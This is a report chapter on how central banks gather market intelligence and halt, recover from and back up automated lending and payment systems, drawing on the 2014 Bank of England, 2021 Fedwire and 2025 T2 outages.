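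Traders also told the New York Fed that announcing its lending one day at a time was helping to keep rates high, because they didn't know whether the lending would continue. That Friday, it published a schedule for the next three weeks. Such an unintended effect is almost impossible to find in data, because nothing records what traders would have done if they had known the plan.

*Market intelligence at central banks* (BIS, 2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of the BIS Markets Committee, where central bankers compared their methods for gathering such information. They valued conversations most where data are missing, incomplete or late. Standard statistics focus on banks, but hedge funds and other non-banks now sometimes set prices in important markets. In 2019, even the Fed had no detailed data on the large part of the repo market in which hedge funds borrow from dealers.

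Carry trades, in which investors borrow in a currency with low interest rates and invest in one with higher rates, are another example. Many investors can build up the same position in several countries at once, and official statistics do not capture its size. When investors closed such positions in early August 2024, their sales amplified the market turmoil. A program that trades foreign currency could badly misjudge a market where such positions have built up, because the prices and volumes it uses may look normal until investors start to sell.

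Staff could ask banks whether they have changed how they bid since the automated system started, whether they can predict its orders, and whether they use the same supplier's cash management model as their competitors. They should ask firms that seem to be losing from the program as well as those doing well, because a trader who has found a way to exploit a rule has no reason to mention it, but one who is losing money as a result might.

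People's predictions of their own behaviour deserve less trust than their accounts of the present. The banks that said in February 2019 they would lend at higher rates may well have believed it. The workshop's participants recommend checking traders' claims against data, and using unusual patterns in the data to decide whom to call. For example, if an alarm shows that payments are settling an hour later than usual, staff can call the three banks whose payments have slowed most.

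AI can help with the preparation. Half the central banks that answered the Markets Committee's survey in late 2024 used it for market intelligence, mostly to sort and analyse public texts or to measure sentiment in the financial press. Some also had tools for gauging how traders interpreted policy decisions, which could help reveal that investors had mistaken an operation for a policy signal. But the usual confidentiality rules prevent central banks from putting much of what traders tell them into outside AI services.

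Automation may also make these conversations rarer. A desk that arranges its own trades talks to dealers to do so, and many of those calls will stop once software places the orders. The workshop's participants stressed that central banks have to build relationships in calm times, because people can be hard to reach once markets are in turmoil. A central bank that automates a desk's trading should therefore schedule regular calls to replace those it loses, and have staff note each warning they hear so they can check later whether it was right.

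## Stopping a system and recovering

When an alarm or a trader's complaint suggests that a program is malfunctioning, staff may have only minutes to decide whether to stop it. Stopping it does not undo what it has already done, so some banks may have spent money they received by mistake, and others may still be waiting for loans they were counting on.

### From halt to review

Suppose 20 banks win loans totalling €4 billion in a morning auction, and a fault makes the program credit each bank with twice the right amount. By the time an employee stops it, 12 banks have received €5 billion instead of €2.5 billion, and the other eight have received none of their €1.5 billion. The central bank then takes seven steps:

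1. Halt new actions. The employee withdraws the program's permission to send orders. Payments that the settlement system has already accepted run to completion, because cutting them off halfway would make it harder to tell who has the money.
2. Freeze the parameters. Nobody changes interest rates, haircuts, limits or code until the cause is clear, and staff save the data and logs. Knight Capital increased its losses by changing the code on healthy servers while it was still trading.
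3. Establish what has settled. Staff compare the auction results with the banks' accounts. The total is only €1 billion too high, which conceals an excess of €2.5 billion at 12 banks and a shortage of €1.5 billion at eight.
4. Switch to the fallback. Staff delete the program's unsent orders and lend the eight banks their €1.5 billion by hand.
5. Correct the positions. The 12 banks pledged collateral only for the loans they won, so the central bank must recover the extra €2.5 billion or get collateral for it before the day ends.
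6. Tell the market what went wrong, how large the error was, and that it carries no message about policy.
7. Review the failure. Somebody outside the trading desk establishes the cause, and the program goes back to shadow running until it has passed its tests again.

The third step has to come before the fourth, or banks may receive money twice. When the Bank of England's RTGS system failed on October 20, 2014, staff manually made some payments to CLS, which settles currency trades between banks around the world. According to Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015), when the system restarted, CLS received 22 duplicates and had to work out whether they were extra money or only extra instructions.

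The sixth step needs the figures from the third, but banks should get a short notice as soon as the program stops. In 2014 the Bank of England noticed the fault at 6:02 am and issued its first press statement at 11:14. It had started preparing the statement about an hour earlier but held it back because it expected a quick repair.

### Who may halt, and on what evidence

Halting should take less authority than restarting, because a wrong halt usually does less damage than a fault that keeps running.

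| Who may halt | On what evidence | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|
| The software itself | An order breaches a limit, or the orders going out do not match those coming in | Its own orders |
| Employee on duty | A figure that nobody can explain within five minutes, or a bank's report of a wrong payment | The program, without asking anyone |
| Risk unit | An alarm about a slow drift that a second source confirms | The program, or part of its authority |
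| Senior official on call | Signs that the balances in the settlement system are wrong | The whole payment system |

Before the program is restarted, the head of the desk and the risk unit should both agree that they know the cause, have reconciled the accounts and have retested the software.

The employee on duty will rarely be certain. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm from letting it run for another ten minutes and *C* the harm from halting a healthy program, halting is the better choice when

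*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a needless halt costs €100,000 and ten more minutes of a real fault cost €900,000, the employee should halt the program once the probability of a real fault reaches 10 percent. Late in the afternoon, banks have little time to find money elsewhere, so a needless halt might also cost €900,000, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. Staff can't do this calculation during an emergency, but the central bank can do it beforehand and give them instructions for different times of day.

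The official on call also has to be reachable. When a Bank of England system failed in 2014, the chief information officer emailed three senior colleagues at 7:23 am, but all three were abroad in other time zones. The first deputy governor to learn of the failure heard about it more than an hour later, through another department. Calling people from a phone list that included stand-ins would have been quicker.

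### A safe state for each system

Halting a program itself affects the market. If banks need €4 billion one morning and the central bank stops lending after €1.5 billion, they are €2.5 billion short. The overnight rate rises, and which banks have their money depends on the order of the program's list. Investors may also wonder whether the central bank has decided to lend less.

Existing loans make the problem worse. If last week's loans of €20 billion fall due on the morning the central bank halts the operation meant to replace them, banks repay the loans and reserves fall by €20 billion, although nobody decided to withdraw them. Each system therefore needs a safe state, a simple way of operating that does limited harm while staff look for the fault.

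| System | Safe state | Main danger if it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lending operation | The standing facility stays open, staff lend by a simple formula, and loans falling due run for one more day on the same terms | Some banks get more or less than they need |
| Collateral system | The last verified prices and haircuts apply, pledged assets stay in place, and a person approves every call and release | Prices fall and loans lose their cover |
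| Payment queue | The system accepts payments and keeps their order, and settles them one at a time once staff have checked the balances | Payments pile up and banks run short of money |

The one-day extension has to be in the loan contracts already, because a central bank can't negotiate it with a hundred banks in a morning.

While a stopped system keeps using old collateral prices, the haircut protects the central bank against small price falls. With a 4 percent haircut, the central bank lends 96 against a bond worth 100. The loan is still covered if the price falls by 3 percent, but after a fall of 6 percent, 2 of the loan is uncovered. The safe state should therefore end, or a person should start making margin calls, once market prices have fallen by perhaps half the haircut. Freezing the pool also hurts banks that need their bonds elsewhere, so staff should be able to release collateral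 that clearly exceeds what a loan requires.

The Bank of England's 2014 restart is a good model for handling the payment queue. Staff switched off the algorithm that matches payments in groups and let the system settle each payment separately. They first released one bank's 157 waiting payments, which took three seconds. They then checked the balances again and reconnected the other banks in a set order.

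Settling payments separately takes more money, though. In the earlier example of gridlock, three banks each held 2 and owed 10 to the next bank in a circle, and an algorithm could settle all three payments at once. Without the algorithm, one bank has to borrow 8 to start the chain. A central bank that switches off the algorithm should be ready to grant more credit during the day. In 2014 the Bank of England asked banks to raise the limits on what they would send one another before being paid back. The company that ran CHAPS, the British scheme for large payments, later said this had briefly created significant risk between the banks, although no problems arose.

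### Correcting a payment that is final

In 2025 the euro area's RTGS system, T2, settled an average of €1.9 trillion a day. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* notes that each payment becomes final during the day, so the recipient can use the money at once. Suppose bank A receives €200 million by mistake at 9:31, pays it to bank B at 9:35, and B pays it to C at 9:40. If the central bank deleted the first payment, A would have paid B with money it never had, and B and C could not be sure that the money they had received was still theirs.

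Once a payment is final, the recipient holds the money but may not be entitled to keep it. In most legal systems A would have to return a mistaken payment, but it would do so by making a new payment, and the central bank might have to go to court to get the money back.

| Correction | What it repairs | What it leaves | How others may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting operation | The total quantity of reserves, or the central bank's holdings of bonds | Gains and losses of individual banks | As a change of policy, unless the central bank explains it |
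| Negotiated reversal | The positions of the banks that received the wrong amounts | Trades that others made in the meantime | As an admission of error that respects finality |
| Compensation | Some of the cost to those who lost money | The quantity of reserves and the market price | As an acceptance of responsibility, and an invitation to claim next time |

For the 12 banks that received too much, a negotiated reversal is best, because the central bank knows who has the money. An offsetting operation could drain €2.5 billion from the market, but it might take the money from other banks and leave the 12 with loans that lack collateral. A bank that has already passed the money on could treat it as an ordinary overnight loan, against extra collateral. It would pay the auction rate, since the error was not its fault. The eight banks that received nothing need compensation only if the fallback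 came too late. If they had to borrow €1.5 billion overnight at one percentage point above the auction rate, the compensation would be about €42,000.

A central bank that buys securities by mistake needs to offset the purchase with another operation, because the sellers dealt in good faith. Suppose a program mistakenly buys €500 million of bonds and pushes the price up to 100.2. If the central bank sells them the same afternoon at 99.9, it loses about €1.5 million and moves the market a second time. If it was already planning to buy more bonds, it can keep these and reduce its next purchase. For example, if it bought an extra $20 billion of Treasury bills one month, it could subtract that amount from the $40 billion planned for the next. That costs almost nothing, but investors who haven't heard about the error will see monthly purchases rise from $40 billion to $60 billion and then drop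 to $20 billion.

Compensation has been small or slow in the cases on record. By March 2015 the Bank of England had paid nine claims for the outage, totalling £4,056.89. A Law Society survey suggested that 30 percent of home sales due that day were delayed until the next day or later, which Deloitte put at about 700 sales. The survey had only 157 responses, but most buyers evidently either didn't claim or lost time and sleep rather than money. The Bank had no procedure for handling claims when the failure happened, and launched its compensation scheme four days later.

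Authorities can also waive a penalty. Under EU rules, whoever fails to deliver securities on time pays a fine. After the euro area's settlement systems broke down in February 2025, national authorities did not expect the fines to apply to failures on February 27 and 28, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025). A waiver takes little time or effort, but it helps only with costs that the authorities themselves impose. For example, it could not help the clients of a Dutch broker who, according to Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), paid interest on loans that never reached them.

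### Three failures of payment systems

Central banks have published few accounts of faulty operational decisions, so the best evidence on recovery comes from outages, none of which involved AI. Deloitte reviewed the British outage in detail, and the ECB described its own outage in its annual report. The Fed explained the outage of Fedwire, the American RTGS system, in short statements that Banking Dive (2021) and other outlets reported. It does not seem to have published a full review.

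| | Bank of England, October 20, 2014 | Fedwire, February 24, 2021 | T2 and T2S, February 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Removing a bank from a list of members exposed three software defects | Automated maintenance started by mistake during business hours | A part of the storage system and its backup failed together |
| Duration | About 9 hours | Roughly 3 hours | About 8 hours for T2 and 10 for T2S |
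| Time to diagnosis | 90 minutes | No published figure | About four hours or more, after a wrong first diagnosis |
| Effects | Delayed home sales; all 142,759 payments settled by 8 pm | All Fed payment services disrupted; payment deadlines affected | Late wages, pensions and welfare payments; more failed securities trades |
| Changes | New board leadership, better tests, scripts for checking balances | Steps to make Fedwire more resilient | New hardware and monitoring; 20 actions, most complete by the end of 2025 |

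Accounts of the Fedwire outage differ. The Stack reports that it lasted from about 11:15 am to 2:17 pm Eastern time, while the Associated Press (2021) reports that Fedwire itself was down from about 12:40 to 3:15 pm. The ECB's annual report lists outages of 10 hours for T2 and 8 hours for T2S, the system that settles securities. These figures look swapped, because T2S failed at 8:07 am and T2 at 10:15 am, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), and both resumed at around 6 pm.

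In London, the weekend's change looked routine, but nobody had removed a member since 2008. In the tests, every bank sent £1 to the new member. Having all the existing members pay one another would have revealed the defect, but none of the tests did this. Staff knew the cause by 7:32 am, so they spent most of the nine hours making sure that the balances were right. The system had restarted by itself after failing, and nobody knew which payments it had settled in between. Staff expected the check to take 60 to 90 minutes, but it took 165, partly because they had to write and test seven database queries that morning.

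The Bank also had a backup system, which it did not use. Staff judged that switching to it would take as long as the repair. Nobody had tested switching back during the week, so the Bank might have had to run the backup, which had fewer functions, until the weekend. Deloitte agreed with the decision but thought an early switch could have reduced the harm to the public. It recommended that the Bank be able to switch to its backup while repairing the main system. The Bank of England (2015) accepted all of the review's recommendations.

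In Frankfurt, by contrast, finding the cause took until the afternoon, but moving to the backup site then took little more than an hour. Crisis managers had first suspected a database error and feared that switching would copy it to the other site. Meanwhile, banks were told to keep adding payments to the queue, according to Tuoi Tre News (2025). The damage would probably have been worse the following day, when many public employees and pensioners were due to be paid.

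The ECB had prepared for such events. Deloitte had reviewed five incidents in the same group of systems in 2020 and found 40 problems, and by July 2025 the ECB and the national central banks had completed 154 of 155 remedial actions, according to BTW Media. An ECB official told Reuters that the hardware had several backups. The supplier called the joint failure unprecedented.

A system can meet its average availability target despite a long outage. T2's target is 99.7 percent, which permits about 12 hours of downtime a year over 255 business days of a little over 16 hours each. T2 met that target in 2025, with 99.8 percent availability, even though it lost most of a working day. The Bank of England aims for 99.95 percent, which allows little more than an hour of downtime a year. A central bank that automates a decision should also set a limit on the longest single interruption.

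### What carries over to automated decisions

Changes to a system are a common cause of failure, as in the British outage. *Operational matters* (Writzl, 2025) traces a delay in T2 in January 2025 to data that staff had loaded for the arrival of the Danish krone three months later. *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (PYMNTS) reports that one software update caused two more T2 outages, on June 29 and July 6, 2026, and that the second took less than an hour to fix. Installing a new version of a learned model is the same sort of change, but its effects are harder to predict from reading what has changed.

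The decision to switch should not wait for a diagnosis. In London and Frankfurt, doubts about the data kept staff from using a backup. With a learned model, the diagnosis could take weeks because there may be no faulty line of code to find. A central bank can instead set a latest time for switching. If payments must settle by 8 pm, and the backup takes two hours to start and four to clear the day's payments, staff should switch at 2 pm whatever they know by then. In 2014, officials did not agree on a decision time until a meeting at 2:20 pm, when the repair was nearly complete.

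The third step, establishing what has settled, takes more work when the system is an AI agent. By the time staff halt it, an agent that handles delayed payments may have told one bank that its money is coming, asked another for documents and changed a payment's priority in the queue. Staff need a log of all these actions, stored where the agent can't alter it. Before restarting the agent, they should also discard its unfinished plan, which may be based on a situation that no longer exists.

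Outages are an incomplete guide to faulty automated decisions, because everyone notices when payments stop. If a model sets haircuts two points too low, the system keeps running and nobody complains. All three outages also mainly delayed payments, whereas a faulty decision may send money to the wrong place. The outage records are useful for learning about diagnosis and backups, but they probably understate how long it takes to notice and correct a wrong decision.

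### Losing a supplier

A central bank can also lose access to a program that is working properly. In 2026 AI developers suspended or held back some of their most capable models over safety concerns, and a developer could do the same to a model that a central bank uses daily. An outage, a contract dispute or a government's export ban would have a similar effect.

CCAF reports that 69 percent of respondents to the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI, and that 65 percent of financial authorities had built internal workflows on outside models. Some institutions that rely on OpenAI also have an alternative. Among firms, 76 percent used OpenAI and 57 percent used Google, so at least 33 percent used both. But a second model can serve as a fallback only if the central bank has put it through the same tests, since it may respond differently to the same instructions. Both models may also run on the same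 company's computers, because three cloud providers serve more than 80 percent of the firms in the survey.

The central bank and the commercial banks could lose the same model at once. Suppose ten large banks use it to manage their payments. When it stops at 11 am, they hold back payments until their own staff take over, and they want more reserves in the meantime. The central bank then has to size a larger lending operation than usual without its program. It should plan its fallback for this case and ask the banks which models they depend on.

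For many operational decisions, a simple rule is a better fallback than a second AI model. A spreadsheet with the old formula can size a lending operation, and fixed limits can hold back the most unusual payments. These rules are less accurate, but they keep working whatever happens to the AI supplier.

### What the fallback must cover

A fallback has to replace everything the program needs as well as the program itself:

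- Data. Staff can see banks' balances, the tax calendar and bond prices without going through the program or its supplier.
- Authority. Somebody on duty may approve an operation of the usual size.
- Credit. Banks can still borrow. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Service Business Continuity Guide* directs banks to the discount window for emergency funding, and in Europe the joint failure of T2 and T2S made it harder for banks to pledge collateral.
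- Messages. Staff can reach every bank if email is down, and have draft announcements ready.
- The way back. Staff know how to return to the program without repeating or losing an order.

Capacity is the most common weakness. The emergency channel that the ECB opened at 11:30 am in February 2025 required banks to enter every payment by hand, and it carried only a few dozen, while T2 settles about 431,000 on an average day. Limiting the channel to payments above €1 million would still have left about 40,000. Size is also a poor guide to urgency, because wages and welfare payments are small but cannot wait. A central bank should decide in advance which payments go first. In 2014 the Bank of England gave priority to currency settlement, and asked banks to put home purchases first only in the afternoon.

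Deloitte told the Bank to rehearse a long outage but did not say how often. Suppose a fault such as an expired password or a changed data format breaks the fallback once every two years on average, and staff discover it only at the next rehearsal. By a rough calculation, the fallback would then be out of order about 21 percent of the time with yearly rehearsals, 6 percent with quarterly ones and 2 percent with monthly ones.

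For a daily lending program, the monthly day of manual operation that preserves staff skills also tests part of the fallback. The central bank could switch to the complete fallback every three months. Once a year, it could include the commercial banks and rehearse losing the supplier at midday, with some of the data wrong and two senior officials unreachable. It should also rehearse after any change of model or supplier.

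Rehearsals on live systems can cause trouble. In October 2025 the ECB's new collateral system had its most serious problems just after a rotation of operations between regions, when banks' updated credit lines reached T2 late. It is better to find such a fault on a day the central bank has chosen, when the staff who can fix it are available and the old arrangement is ready to take over again.
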